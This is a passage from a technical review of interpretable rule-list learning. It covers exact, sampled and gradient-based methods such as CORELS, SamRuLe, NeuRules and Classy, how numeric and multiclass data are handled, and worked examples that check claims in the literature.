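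Rudin and Ertekin's method lets a user add constraints, such as a false positive rate of at most 20%, without designing a new algorithm. CORELS would need new bounds for that. Rudin and Ertekin acknowledge that their method takes longer than greedy ones and cannot handle huge data sets. The recidivism data would need more than 750,000 case-and-rule variables. According to *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020), the method could not prove its lists optimal on the data sets Rudin and Ertekin tested, which had at most 3,000 cases and 60 features. CORELS adopted some of the method's bounds, including the one on support.

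### Lists from satisfiability solvers

Yu and colleagues search without a pool of candidate rules. They translate the search into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver looks for a way to make a large set of true-or-false statements all true. They represent the list as a row of N slots, each of which can hold a test or an outcome. The recidivism list would take nine slots, five for its tests and four for its outcomes. For each case and slot, other variables record whether an earlier rule has captured the case and whether the case still meets the current rule's condition up to that slot. The solver looks for the arrangement with the most unused slots. If no arrangement works for a given N, the program raises N and tries again.

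One version finds the shortest list with no training errors. Another allows errors and minimises their number plus a penalty for every slot. A rule with two tests takes up three slots and is penalised for each, whereas CORELS adds the same penalty λ for every rule, however many tests it has.

They argue that pre-mining can discard a condition that looks worthless alone but is useful at a particular place in a list. This is a fair objection to pools chosen by how well each rule predicts. It is weaker against CORELS, which keeps every condition of up to two tests that fits enough cases, however badly it predicts alone. But the objection applies fully to the two-test limit.

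The small example in the paper shows how easily one can be wrong about the shortest list without a solver. It has eight cases and five features, and Yu and colleagues give this list as optimal, with a size of seven:

- if A, then yes
- else if B, then no
- else if C, then yes
- else no

The list "if A then yes, else if C and not B then yes, else no" also classifies all eight cases correctly, and its size is six.

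The number of statements grows with the product of slots, cases and features, so large data sets are difficult. To save time, Yu and colleagues also build lists one class at a time, putting all the rules for one outcome before those for the next. This may make the list longer than necessary, because an exception can no longer come before the general rule and must be written into that rule's condition. They report more accurate lists than earlier exact methods, but they also credit CORELS with proving optimality on hundreds of thousands of cases. They think CORELS's main weakness is handling many features, because the number of possible conditions grows so quickly. The CORELS experiments used at most 28 yes-no features and 189 conditions.

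### Searching a random sample

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, deal with the number of cases instead. Their program SamRuLe draws a random sample of the training data, runs CORELS on it, and returns the best list for the sample. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this list satisfies

loss ≤ best loss + ε × (the larger of the best loss and θ)

on the full data. The loss is R, and the user chooses δ, ε and θ.

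Among very many lists, some will look better on a sample than they are. Pellegrina and Vandin measure this risk by the *VC-dimension*, the largest number of cases that the allowed lists can label in every possible way. For lists of at most k rules with at most z tests each on d features, they prove that it is at most about kz × log₂(2ed/z) + 2, where e ≈ 2.718. The required sample size grows in proportion to this number and to 1/(ε²θ), but doesn't depend on the size of the full data set.

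SamRuLe was tested on eight data sets, mostly with one test per rule and a limit of three to eight rules. It was up to a hundred times as fast as CORELS. On the Adult data, which record whether people earn more than $50,000, the best possible loss was 0.176. In each of ten runs, SamRuLe found either the best list or one of two variants with losses of 0.1763 and 0.1775. The variants differed from the best list only in their second rule.

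Six of the eight data sets used to measure the speed-up were too small to need sampling, so Pellegrina and Vandin copied every row 100 or 200 times. The Adult data set, for example, has 32,561 rows. With ε = 0.5 and θ = 0.025, their formula gives a sample size of about 32,500, which is 1% of the copied data but practically all of the original, so sampling would have saved almost nothing without the copying. The other two data sets, with 5 and 11 million rows, are large enough for the method to save time without copying.

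The guarantee is also much looser than the results. At the same settings, it allows a loss of up to 0.264 on Adult. The Bayesian program of Yang, Rudin and Seltzer returned a list within that limit, with a loss of 0.238, even though the list does not use capital gains, the feature that matters most in the best list. The theorem therefore does not guarantee errors as small as those observed on these data sets.

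The same mathematics gives a rough idea of how well a CORELS result applies to new cases. For example, a search might cover lists of up to three rules, each using up to two of the 13 features. If the best of these lists has a loss of 0.35 on the 6,217 Florida training cases, and those cases are a random sample of a larger population, the bound of Pellegrina and Vandin puts its loss in that population at no more than about 0.41, with 95% confidence. This only holds for future defendants if they resemble past ones.

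SamRuLe always had the lowest loss in a comparison with approximate programs, and it never needed more than 18 minutes. The Bayesian program matched or nearly matched its loss on four data sets and was up to four times as fast on two. RIPPER had the highest loss wherever it finished, and it failed to finish within 12 hours on two data sets. The copied rows probably put RIPPER at a disadvantage, because it prunes each rule on held-out cases, and most of these would have been copies of the cases it had used to grow the rule.

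### Exact and near-exact methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from finding one best list to finding all the good ones. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) credits Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) with an exact method for finding every near-optimal rule list, but notes that such methods slow down badly as the pool grows, as the lists get longer, or as the user accepts lists further from the optimum. Babbar, Boner and colleagues, whose falling trees were described earlier, changed an existing search for falling rule lists to return many good lists, which they used as a baseline.

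*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents PRAXIS, a program that searches for good decision trees. It quickly estimates how good each branch could become and drops branches that look too poor, so it may miss some good trees. A modified version for rule lists provably misses no good list within a chosen depth. The proof relies on the fact that at every step of a list, one of the two branches is already a final prediction, so it cannot turn out better than estimated. The modified version keeps more candidates, and the paper favors the original for finding good trees in practice.

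*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method that generates new rules while it optimises, rather than choosing from a fixed pool. Finding the best next rule exactly is NP-hard, so the method uses a fast tree-based heuristic. However, it produces a weighted sum of rules, so a reader has to add up votes instead of stopping at the first match.

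The value of exact search depends on how much greedy programs lose. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) argues that greedy models are often optimal or nearly so when compared with a computed optimum, but the study it cites for this is about decision trees. For lists, the SamRuLe experiments suggest the opposite about RIPPER, with the reservation about copied rows, while the Bayesian program came close to the optimum on half of the data sets. Without an exact or sampled search, users would not know whether it had come close on their own data.

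## Categorical inputs and how numbers are turned into them

If-then rules can test numbers directly, and RIPPER and CN2 both learn such tests. The Bayesian and exact programs are stricter about their inputs. Angelino and colleagues define CORELS only for binary features, and *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) makes the same assumption. Angelino and colleagues therefore had to divide age and number of prior offences into ranges such as "18–20" and "2–3" before running CORELS, which could choose only among those ranges.

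### Why the pool has to stay small

Bayesian and exact programs build rule lists from a pool of conditions that mining programs have already found. They store each condition as a string with one bit per training case, and each extra condition multiplies the number of lists they may have to consider. Conventional association rule mining needs purely categorical data (*Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, 2026).

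A numeric feature with 1,000 distinct values needs only 999 thresholds, one for each gap between neighboring values, because moving a threshold within a gap doesn't change which cases in the data satisfy the test. Each threshold gives two tests, "at most" and "above", for a total of 1,998. If a condition can join two tests, it can also describe a range, such as "above 60 and at most 80", and there are 498,501 possible ranges. With several such features, a condition can also combine tests on different features.

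| Numeric features with 1,000 values each | Conditions with one test | Conditions with one or two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,998 | 500,499 |
| 2 | 3,996 | 4,993,002 |
| 10 | 19,980 | 184,645,170 |

A bit string for 10,000 cases takes 1,250 bytes, so storing one for each condition in the largest of these pools would take about 231 gigabytes. Even the smallest pool, with 1,998 conditions, allows almost 8 billion lists of three rules, compared with 1.8 million for the 122 conditions in the recidivism data.

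With λ = 0.01 and evenly spread values, the support filter lets CORELS drop only 18 of the 999 thresholds, those that separate less than 1% of the cases from the rest. The other bounds are also less effective, because neighbouring thresholds here differ on only ten cases in 10,000, and such strongly correlated features slow CORELS down.

For these reasons people usually give such programs only a few cuts per feature, typically two to five according to *Neuro-Symbolic Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2024). A proof of optimality then holds only for those cuts.

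### Cutting a numeric feature into ranges

*Discretisation* means choosing cut points that divide a numeric feature into ranges. The simplest method makes all ranges equally wide. Another puts the same number of cases into each range. Both methods are fast, but neither uses the outcome, so they can split a group of cases that belong together, as *Adaptive MSD-Splitting* (2026) points out.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The running temperatures of 120 machines are spread evenly between 40 and 100 °C. All 40 machines between 60 and 80 °C broke down, and no others did. The table gives the errors of the best possible rule list when each test can only check whether the temperature lies in one of the ranges.

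| Number of equal ranges | Cuts | Errors of the best list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 60, 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 55, 70, 85 | 20 |
| 5 | 52, 64, 76, 88 | 16 |
| 10 | every 6 degrees | 8 |

With a single cut at 70, each half contains 20 breakdowns among 60 machines, so "no breakdown" is the better prediction on both sides. CORELS would return the default rule alone and prove that its pool contains nothing better, even though the data follow a perfect pattern. Three ranges happen to recover that pattern, but four do worse. Ten ranges still leave eight errors, and the list then needs four rules to cover one band of temperatures.

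Because the temperatures are evenly spread, ranges with equal counts would have the same boundaries. The two methods differ on uneven data. If a faulty sensor recorded one machine at 1,000 °C, three ranges of equal width would each span 320 degrees, and all the other machines would fall in the first. The boundaries of ranges with equal counts would hardly change.

A method that Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani published in 1993 uses the outcome. It tries every threshold, measures how much each one lowers the average entropy of the two sides, and takes the best. It then repeats this within each side. A cut stays only if its gain in entropy exceeds a limit derived from minimum description length:

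gain > [log₂(N − 1) + log₂(3ᶜ − 2) − (c × E − c₁ × E₁ − c₂ × E₂)] / N

N is the number of cases in the group, c the number of different outcomes among them, and E their entropy. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two sides of the cut. For the machines, a cut at 70 °C has a gain of zero. A cut at 60 °C lowers the entropy from 0.918 to 0.667, a gain of 0.252, which is above the limit of 0.082. Among the 80 machines above 60 °C, a cut at 80 °C then gains a full bit, so the method finds the band exactly. With only 12 machines in the same proportions, the limit rises to 0.536, above the gain, so the method makes no cut and temperature drops out of the data.

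ChiMerge, another well-known method that uses the outcome, works in the opposite direction. It starts with each value in its own range and merges neighbouring ranges whose outcomes are statistically similar.

Most methods cut each feature independently of the others, as *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) points out. Suppose machines break down when exactly one of temperature and load is above its midpoint. Half of the machines at every temperature break down, as do half at every load. No threshold on either feature reduces entropy, so the entropy method discards both, although this rule list makes no errors: "if hot and heavily loaded, then no breakdown, else if hot, then breakdown, else if heavily loaded, then breakdown, else no breakdown".

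RIPPER doesn't need this preparation because it picks its thresholds while it grows a rule. It adds one test at a time, so it tries each threshold only once per step. For the 120 machines, it would find a lower limit near 60 and then an upper limit near 80. Researchers often bin numeric features for it anyway. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) divides them into ten equal bins for RIPPER, and *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* tunes the number of bins between 5 and 15 for RIPPER and between 3 and 9 for CORELS. Such comparisons probably understate how well RIPPER handles numeric features.

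### RL-Net: gradient descent on features cut in advance

*Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, needs no pool of conditions. For each number in the model, the program computes whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error, then moves all the numbers a small step in the directions that reduce it. The amount of computation per step depends on the number of rules and features, not on how many conditions one could form from the features.

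*RL-Net* (Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen, 2023) uses this method to learn rule lists from yes-no features. In the network, each rule has a weight for every feature: +1 if the feature must be true, −1 if it must be false, and 0 if the rule doesn't include it. The rule adds up the weights of the features that are true for a case, subtracts the number of +1 weights, and adds 1. The result is 1 if the case meets the condition and lower otherwise. For the condition "A and C and not D", a case with A and C but not D gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If D is also true, the result is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

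A second layer turns the rules into a list. Each rule that fits adds 1 to its own total and subtracts 1 from the total of every rule below it. Negative totals become zero, so only the first rule that fits ends up with a 1. The weights in this layer never change. A last layer learns which outcome goes with each rule.

RL-Net places its cut points at quantiles, so that each interval holds about the same number of examples, and makes one yes-no feature per cut. This turns the 10 numeric features of the Magic telescope data into 90 yes-no features. The 14 features of the Adult income data become 128. A network can easily handle 128 inputs, but the cuts stay fixed during training.

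Training can also end in a poor solution. Dierckx and colleagues ran the program ten times per data set from different random starts, and on two data sets the accuracy varied by up to 10 percentage points. RIPPER was generally a little more accurate.

### NeuRules: learning the cuts, the rules and the order together

Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, presented a program called NeuRules that gives each rule its own cut points and learns them along with everything else. An ordinary test such as "a < x < b" is unsuitable for gradient descent. Moving a from 60.0 to 60.1 usually changes no prediction and occasionally flips one outright, so the program has no slope to follow. NeuRules replaces the test with a smooth version:

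π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

If x lies well inside the range, both exponentials are close to 0 and π is close to 1. If x lies well outside, one of them is very large and π is close to 0. The *temperature* t, which is unrelated to the machines, sets how gradually π changes. The table gives π for a range from a = 0.3 to b = 0.7 on a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

| x | t = 0.2 | t = 0.05 | t = 0.01 |
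|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When the temperature t is high, even a value far outside the range gets a score above zero, so its case can still move a or b towards that value. As t approaches 0, the function approaches the ordinary test of whether the value is in the range.

**The "and".** A rule combines its tests with weights w, one for each feature. A natural choice is the weighted harmonic mean, Σw / Σ(w/π). It is 1 if every test is 1, it is 0 if any test with a positive weight is 0, and a feature with weight 0 drops out of the rule. But once a single test is 0 for a case, the mean stays at 0 whatever happens to the other tests and weights. Training then gets no signal that dropping the failed test would help. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small slack η:

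h = Σw / Σ[w × (1 + η) / (π + η)], with η = ε / Σw

Suppose a machine has a rescaled temperature of 0.50 and a load of 0.25, and a rule requires both to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, with weights of 1. At t = 0.05 the tests are 0.96 and 0.27, and h is 0.42. If one test were exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, the plain harmonic mean would be 0, while h is 0.001 for ε = 0.001. Cutting the weight of the failed test from 1 to 0.01 would then raise h to 0.09, so h now has a slope that leads towards dropping the test. In general, a failed test with weight w keeps h at or below ε/(w + ε).

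The paper's claim that the weights of failed tests shrink at every update, producing short rules without a separate penalty for length, seems too strong. Raising the weight of a failed test always lowers h, but gradient descent lowers the weight only when a higher h would reduce the error. When the rule should not apply to the case, gradient descent raises the weight, so a test that usefully excludes the case stays in the rule.

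**The order.** Each rule also has a learned priority p. In a finished list, h is 0 or 1 for each rule, so the rule with the largest h × p is the highest-priority rule that fits, and it decides the case. During training, every rule gets a share of the decision:

share of rule i = e^((hᵢ × pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all rules)

The gᵢ are random numbers that sometimes give lower rules the largest weight, so that those rules keep receiving updates. τ is a second temperature. Suppose three rules have priorities of 3, 2 and 1 and values of 0.42, 0.96 and 1.00 for some machine. The products are 1.26, 1.92 and 1.00. Without the random numbers, rule 2 gets 52% of the weight at τ = 1 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. The prediction is the average of the rules' outcome scores, weighted by these shares.

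Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for rules that capture too few or too many cases. In the tuned settings, the target range for each rule is 20% to 90% of cases. The ten rules used in the main experiments cannot all reach 20%, since their shares add up to 100%. The penalty therefore mildly favours rules of equal size, which works against the small exceptions that often come first in a good list.

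Both temperatures stay high for the first half of training and then fall steadily, t from 0.2 to 0.05 and τ from 1 to 0.1, a process called annealing. The pseudocode printed with this schedule would lower τ only to about 0.78, presumably by mistake. At the end, the program fixes the cut points, keeps every test with a weight above zero, and sorts the rules by priority to produce an ordinary rule list.

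The finished list may still differ slightly from the trained model. At t = 0.05, a value just outside a range still partly counts as inside it, as the 0.27 in the table shows, but the finished list treats it as fully outside. A test with a tiny positive weight barely affects h during training but becomes a full requirement in the finished list.

The paper prints part of a list for heart disease:

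- if no chest pain, no chest pain on exercise, and ST depression between 0.88 and 5.24, then yes
- else if no chest pain, aged between 45.5 and 66.4, and female, then yes
- else if resting blood pressure below 151, ST depression below 2.65, and "Thal" normal, then no

ST depression, a measurement from a heart tracing, has one range in the first rule and another in the third, which a single set of coarse cuts would rarely allow. Letting each rule set its own ranges makes rules longer. Over all data sets, the median NeuRules rule had four tests and the mean was almost eight, while the median for CORELS, RIPPER and the Bayesian program was two.

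### How much each part contributes

Xu and colleagues removed one part of NeuRules at a time and measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The averages in the main text differ from those in the appendix, which lists the results by data set.

| Change to NeuRules | Average fall in F1, main text | Average fall in F1, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges, fixed in advance | 0.04 | 0.05 |
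| Cuts from k-means, which groups nearby values | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Order of the rules fixed in advance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No slack in the "and" | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The appendix figure for k-means cannot reflect the effect of the cut points alone. Two of the data sets, on Android malware and phishing websites, have no numeric features, yet F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.33 on one and from 0.90 to 0.40 on the other, so something else must have changed in those runs. The results for equal ranges look more trustworthy, since F1 hardly changes on these two data sets. On the four data sets with only numeric features, equal ranges lower F1 by 0.11 on average.

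The loss from using a fixed order also varies widely across data sets, which the average doesn't show. The median loss is about 0.01, but Ring, where F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.56, accounts for more than a third of the total. The two biggest falls in the table from Xu and colleagues are on Ring and Phoneme, which have 7,400 and 5,404 cases. Yet they suggest that learning the order matters most on large data sets, and name two with at least 30,000 cases.

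Ring has 20 features, all numeric, and is the best case for learned cut points. NeuRules scored 0.92 there, 0.09 ahead of the next method, but only 0.75 when it used equal ranges instead. However, Xu and colleagues gave the combinatorial programs, in which they include RIPPER, five cut points per feature. This put them at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show how NeuRules compares with a greedy program that chooses its own thresholds.

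In a more controlled experiment in the 2024 version of the work, Xu and colleagues generated artificial data from rule lists with random ranges and varied the number of tests per rule from two to eight. NeuRules had its largest lead at eight. This is unsurprising because small errors compound. If a coarse cut is right for 90% of the cases on each feature, independently, then eight such cuts are all right for only 43%.

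An outside test supports the annealing. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* trained NeuRules in other ways, including the *straight-through* method, which predicts with strict rules and uses the smooth versions only to compute slopes. On a benchmark of 42 data sets, straight-through training scored about four points lower on a 100-point scale than the original method. A third method, which runs the strict and smooth models side by side, came within about one point of the original. Training on a smooth model doesn't suit every kind of rule learner, though. It lowered the score of the paper's own program, which adds up points from many rules, by about eight points.

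Xu and colleagues state several limitations, the first being that the user must fix the length of the list in advance. A gradient for the length would have to capture how adding or removing a rule affects the order and conditions of all the others, and they see no simple way to compute that. The user must also choose the temperature schedule and other settings, though when they varied the settings one at a time, only a learning rate of 0.5 did noticeable harm. In the 2024 version, they add that NeuRules cannot guarantee an optimal list, whereas CORELS can, and that its conditions can join tests only with "and".

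### Exact search over every threshold

Work on decision trees suggests that exact programs need not rely on coarse cuts either. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, start from every candidate threshold, placed midway between neighbouring values. Turning each threshold into a separate yes-no feature would be too slow, since the running time grows exponentially with the number of features, but thresholds on the same feature have an order, which allows a shortcut.

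Suppose the best tree that starts with a certain threshold makes 40 errors, and the search has already found a tree with 25. Moving the threshold past one case sends only that case to the other branch, which can remove at most one error. Thresholds within 15 cases of this one therefore can't lead to a tree with fewer than 25 errors, so the program can skip them.

ConTree, an earlier program that used this idea, finds optimal trees of up to four levels on medium-sized data. It may return a poor, unbalanced tree if the user stops it early, because it finishes one branch before starting the next. The version by Kiossou and colleagues starts close to the tree a greedy program would build and gradually allows more departures from it. It still finds the optimum if it runs to the end, and it gave better results than ConTree at depths of four and five when time was limited.

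*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to all near-optimal trees. It stores each group of cases as a bit string, much as CORELS does. Thresholds are nested, since every case with x at most 60 also has x at most 61, so if no case in a group has x at most 61, the program can skip all lower thresholds too. An approximate version had a median speed-up of 270 times and still found nearly all of the trees. The experiments also showed that with only a few cuts per feature, the search can miss good trees and overlook important features.

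The skipping argument carries over to rule lists, because moving one rule's threshold past m cases changes the deciding rule for only those m cases. In the recidivism example with 1,000 people, the best list had an R equivalent to 350 errors. If a prefix had a lower bound of 375 errors, CORELS could also discard every prefix that differs only in having one numeric threshold moved past 25 people or fewer.

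Other parts carry over less well. The tree programs check one threshold at each branching, but a list rule with two numeric tests has two, so it can have up to a million candidate combinations instead of a thousand. The identical-cases bound, which mattered most on the recidivism data, would also help CORELS little, because few cases share all their features when the numbers are exact. On the other hand, a list leaves only one group of cases after each rule, while a tree leaves two after each branching. Both papers study only trees, so how these effects balance for lists is an open question.

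### Categories with thousands of values

Categorical features can also make a pool too large. The usual method creates one yes-no feature per category, and one feature in the data of *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* has 15,416 categories. Most of these are too rare to be useful. If a condition must fit at least 1% of the cases, at most 100 categories can qualify, since each case belongs to only one. The others could be useful only in groups, and the number of possible groups is enormous.

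The paper's own program learns the groups when a feature has more than 32 categories. It places each category at a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each test checks whether a category lies in a certain region. Training keeps categories together if treating them alike improves the predictions, and a penalty pulls each category towards a target distance from the centre, which is larger for rarer categories. The reader sees a test such as "x is in {A, F, G}", though with thousands of categories the set can be too long to read.

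For most of the competing programs, the paper replaces each category with its average effect on the outcome in the training data, smoothed to allow for rare categories. This encoding is compact, but a test then refers to a group such as "employers with a past default rate above 30%" instead of a particular employer. For programs that accept only yes-no features, the averages must also be split into ranges.

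## Outcomes with more than two classes

CN2 and RIPPER both learn rule lists for several classes. The Bayesian and exact programs handle only two, and researchers disagree about how hard it would be to extend them. Angelino and colleagues restrict CORELS to two classes but call the extension to more "straightforward". Proença and van Leeuwen argue that it is harder, because favouring one class has uncertain consequences for all the others and the search loses the pruning that makes two-class problems manageable. Later in the same paper, they grant that the extension would be easy in theory but say the programs would not scale in practice.

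### Which bounds survive

The number of lists that CORELS has to consider does not depend on the number of classes. The best outcome for each rule is still the most common class among the cases it captures. However, the number of classes could change how many of these lists the bounds rule out. The table compares the bounds for two classes and for C classes.

| Bound | Two classes | C classes |
|---|---|---|
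| Errors already made | prefix errors + λ per rule | the same |
| Support | each rule gets at least a share λ of all cases right | the same |
| Order | keep only the best order of the same conditions | the same |
| Identical cases | errors at least equal the smaller class | errors at least equal all but the largest class |
| Length of the best list | at most 1/(2λ) | at most (1 − 1/C)/λ |

The arguments for the first three bounds hold for any number of classes.

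The identical-cases bound needs only a small change. If 40 people are alike in every feature and their outcomes split 18, 12 and 10 across three classes, any rule list makes at least 22 errors on them.

The limit on a rule list's length can loosen with more classes because it depends on the errors of the empty list, which can misclassify up to 1 − 1/C of the cases with C classes. For λ = 0.01, the limit is 50 rules with two classes, 80 with five and 94 with 18, and it can never exceed 100. These are worst cases, in which all classes are the same size. If the most common class makes up 70% of the data, the limit is 30 rules for any number of classes. The limit falls further as the search finds better lists.

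Several classes allow a stricter version of the lookahead bound. In the published version, any extension of a prefix adds at least λ to its lower bound b. Suppose λ is 0.01 and, for each of five classes, the cases the prefix has not captured make up at least 1% of all cases. The default can predict only one of these classes. For each of the other four, the list either needs another rule or gets all the remaining cases of that class wrong, and either one adds at least 0.01 to R. Every list that starts with this prefix therefore has an R of at least b + 0.04.

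The claim that pruning is lost is too strong, at least for CORELS. The worry that exact search becomes too slow in practice is better founded, because a list needs at least C − 1 rules to predict all C classes, and long lists slow the search. With ten classes, a list needs at least nine rules, and 122 conditions can form about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ lists of that length.

Rare classes are the other difficulty, because under the support bound a class that makes up less than λ of the data cannot have a rule of its own. A user who wants rules for a class with 0.5% of the cases needs a λ of 0.005 or lower. A small λ weakens the other bounds and slows the search, as it did on the New York police data, which have only two classes. Neither paper reports timings for an exact search with more than two classes.

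### Learning one class at a time

The older programs mostly turn the problem into a series of two-class problems. RIPPER sorts the classes from rarest to most common. It learns rules that separate the rarest class from everything else, removes the cases they capture, and moves on to the next class. The most common class gets no rules and becomes the default.

Proença and van Leeuwen use an example data set of 101 zoo animals, with 41 mammals, 20 birds, 13 fish, 10 invertebrates, 8 bugs, 5 reptiles and 4 amphibians. RIPPER would start with the amphibians. It grows rules on about two thirds of the data, so it would have two or three amphibians to learn from. Starting with rare classes at least ensures that the program looks for rules for them before broad rules for the large classes can capture their cases. The drawback is that the list identifies mammals only as the animals that no earlier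 rule fits.

The rules for each class form a block, so their order within the block doesn't matter, but the order of the blocks does. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that a reader can interpret a rule only for the cases that no rule for a higher-ranked class covers. In RIPPER's version of the zoo list, a rule for birds would implicitly exclude every animal that fits a rule for amphibians, reptiles, bugs, invertebrates or fish. A rule for one class also can't go between two rules for another, so exceptions have to go into the rules' conditions.

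The alternative is to learn a separate classifier for each class against all the others, with no order among the classes. CORELS can be used this way without modification, by running it once per class. However, the combined answers may not identify a single class. Seven yes-no lists can give 128 combinations of answers for one animal, and only seven of these have exactly one yes. The rest have either no yes or more than one. Estimated probabilities can settle these cases, but then the explanation of a single prediction consists of seven rules, one from each list. Although each list would be provably optimal for its own class, the combined classifier may not be optimal.

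Rare classes are also a problem here. Amphibians make up 4% of the zoo, so a list that always answers "not an amphibian" is wrong only 4% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the best list for amphibians can have at most three rules, and it may well have none.

Programs that learn unordered rules for each class settle conflicts between rules in different ways. Clark and Boswell's later version of CN2 can learn such rules, and it takes a weighted average of the class probabilities of all the rules that fit a case. FURIA, a descendant of RIPPER, uses fuzzy rules, which can partly fit a case, and adds up their weighted support for each class. Yang and van Leeuwen object that FURIA gives no single rule as the reason for a prediction, and that CN2 handles overlaps between rules only after it has learned them.

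### Classy: one list for all classes

Proença and van Leeuwen built a program called Classy that learns a single list for all classes at once. It gives each rule a probability for every class, so no rule has to belong to one class. This is the list it learned for the zoo:

| Condition | Animals captured |
|---|---|
| no backbone | 10 invertebrates, 8 bugs |
| else does not breathe | 13 fish, 1 reptile |
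| else has feathers | 20 birds |
| else gives no milk | 4 reptiles, 4 amphibians |
| else | 41 mammals |

The list classifies 87% of new animals correctly. Its first rule narrows the seven classes to two without choosing between them, which RIPPER's rules cannot do. But if the user wants a single class for each animal, a list with four rules and a default can predict at most five of the seven. This one never predicts "bug", and it can predict only one of reptile and amphibian, which are tied.

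Classy computes these probabilities with the Laplace estimate, which adds one case to each class. With many classes, the added cases strongly affect the estimates for small groups. The second rule captures 14 animals, of which 13 (93%) are fish, but its estimated probability for fish is 14/21, or 67%.

#### The score

Classy chooses every rule by minimum description length, which RIPPER uses only at certain steps. Classy tries to minimize the total number of bits needed to encode the list and the class labels of the training data.

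The list costs

L(list) = L_N(number of rules) + Σ [L_N(k) + k × log₂ V]

where the sum runs over the rules, k is the number of tests in a rule and V is the number of yes-no features. L_N is a standard code for whole numbers of any size:

L_N(i) = 1.52 + log₂ i + log₂ log₂ i + …

with only the positive terms included. It gives 1.5 bits for the number 1, 2.5 bits for 2 and 4.5 bits for 4. The user doesn't have to state an expected length, as in the Bayesian methods, and the cost grows slowly. The zoo list has four rules with one test each, chosen from 35 features, and takes 31.1 bits.

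To encode the labels, imagine sending them one at a time to someone who already has the list and the animals' features. Before each label, both sides use the Laplace estimate from the labels sent so far to work out how probable each class is. A label with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. For the rule about feathers, the first "bird" has a probability of 1/7 and takes 2.8 bits. The second has a probability of 2/8 and takes 2 bits, and the twentieth takes only 0.4. The total for a rule doesn't depend on the order of the labels:

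L(labels) = log₂ [ (U + C − 1)! / ((C − 1)! × U₁! × U₂! × … × U_C!) ]

Here U is the number of training cases the rule captures, U₁ to U_C are the numbers in each class, and C is the number of classes. With two classes, this quantity is the likelihood factor in Bayesian Rule Lists, written in bits. The two methods therefore measure fit to the data in the same way, but differ in how they penalise complexity and how they search.

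The labels in the zoo example take 110.4 bits with the list, so the total is 141.5 bits. Without rules, the labels alone would take about 255 bits.

Each extra rule adds more to the code length when there are more classes, because the code estimates the class probabilities separately for every rule. Ten cases of the same class take 3.5 bits if there are two possible classes and 13 bits if there are seven. Classy is therefore less likely to split off small classes. Even a single test that separated the eight bugs perfectly from the ten other invertebrates would save only 7.9 bits on the labels, and the test itself would take 7.5 bits to write down. If the separation took two tests, adding the rule would make the total code longer.

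#### The gain of one rule

Classy builds its list by sequential covering, choosing each condition from a pool and stopping when no rule would reduce the total encoding length. Since a new rule captures only cases that would otherwise fall to the default rule, Classy only has to recompute the encoding length of those cases.

Suppose a rule list for classifying machines already has one rule, and the default classifies the remaining 30: 10 with a bearing fault, 10 with a leak and 10 without a fault. Each machine has eight yes-no features. The table compares two invented conditions for the second rule, with counts in the order bearing fault, leak, no fault.

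| | Vibrates | Less than a year old |
|---|---|---|
| Machines captured | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Machines left to the default | 2, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 0 |
| Bits for the labels before | 51.29 | 51.29 |
| Bits for the labels after | 5.49 + 33.46 = 38.95 | 18.64 + 18.64 = 37.28 |
| Bits saved on the labels | 12.34 | 14.01 |
| Cost of the rule | 5.52 | 5.52 |
| Gain | 6.82 | 8.49 |
| Gain per captured machine | 0.85 | 0.57 |

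Each rule adds 5.52 bits: 1 bit because the list now has two rules instead of one, 1.52 to specify that the condition has one test, and 3 to specify which of the eight features it uses. The calculation treats all three classes together, so Classy doesn't need an order for learning them.

The age condition has the larger total gain, but Classy chooses by gain per captured case, so it picks "vibrates". Proença and van Leeuwen argue that a greedy program should avoid large, moderately accurate rules early on, because it cannot undo them. The same kind of mistake put "old" ahead of "serviced" in the earlier example with ten machines.

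Choosing by gain per case doesn't always give the shortest total length. After "vibrates", the age condition would save 5.25 bits on the labels but take 5.77 bits to encode, so Classy would leave it out. If nothing else in the pool helps, the finished list is 1.67 bits longer than the one that starts with age. In the experiments, choosing by gain per case compressed the data at least as well as choosing by total gain on 11 of 17 data sets, and it gave a higher AUC on 15.

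#### What there is to tune

The score has no settings for the user to choose, but the pool of conditions still matters. Proença and van Leeuwen allowed up to four tests per condition and required each condition to fit at least 5% of the cases in some class, which gave pools of up to 332,560 conditions. The Bayesian program could handle only about 300.

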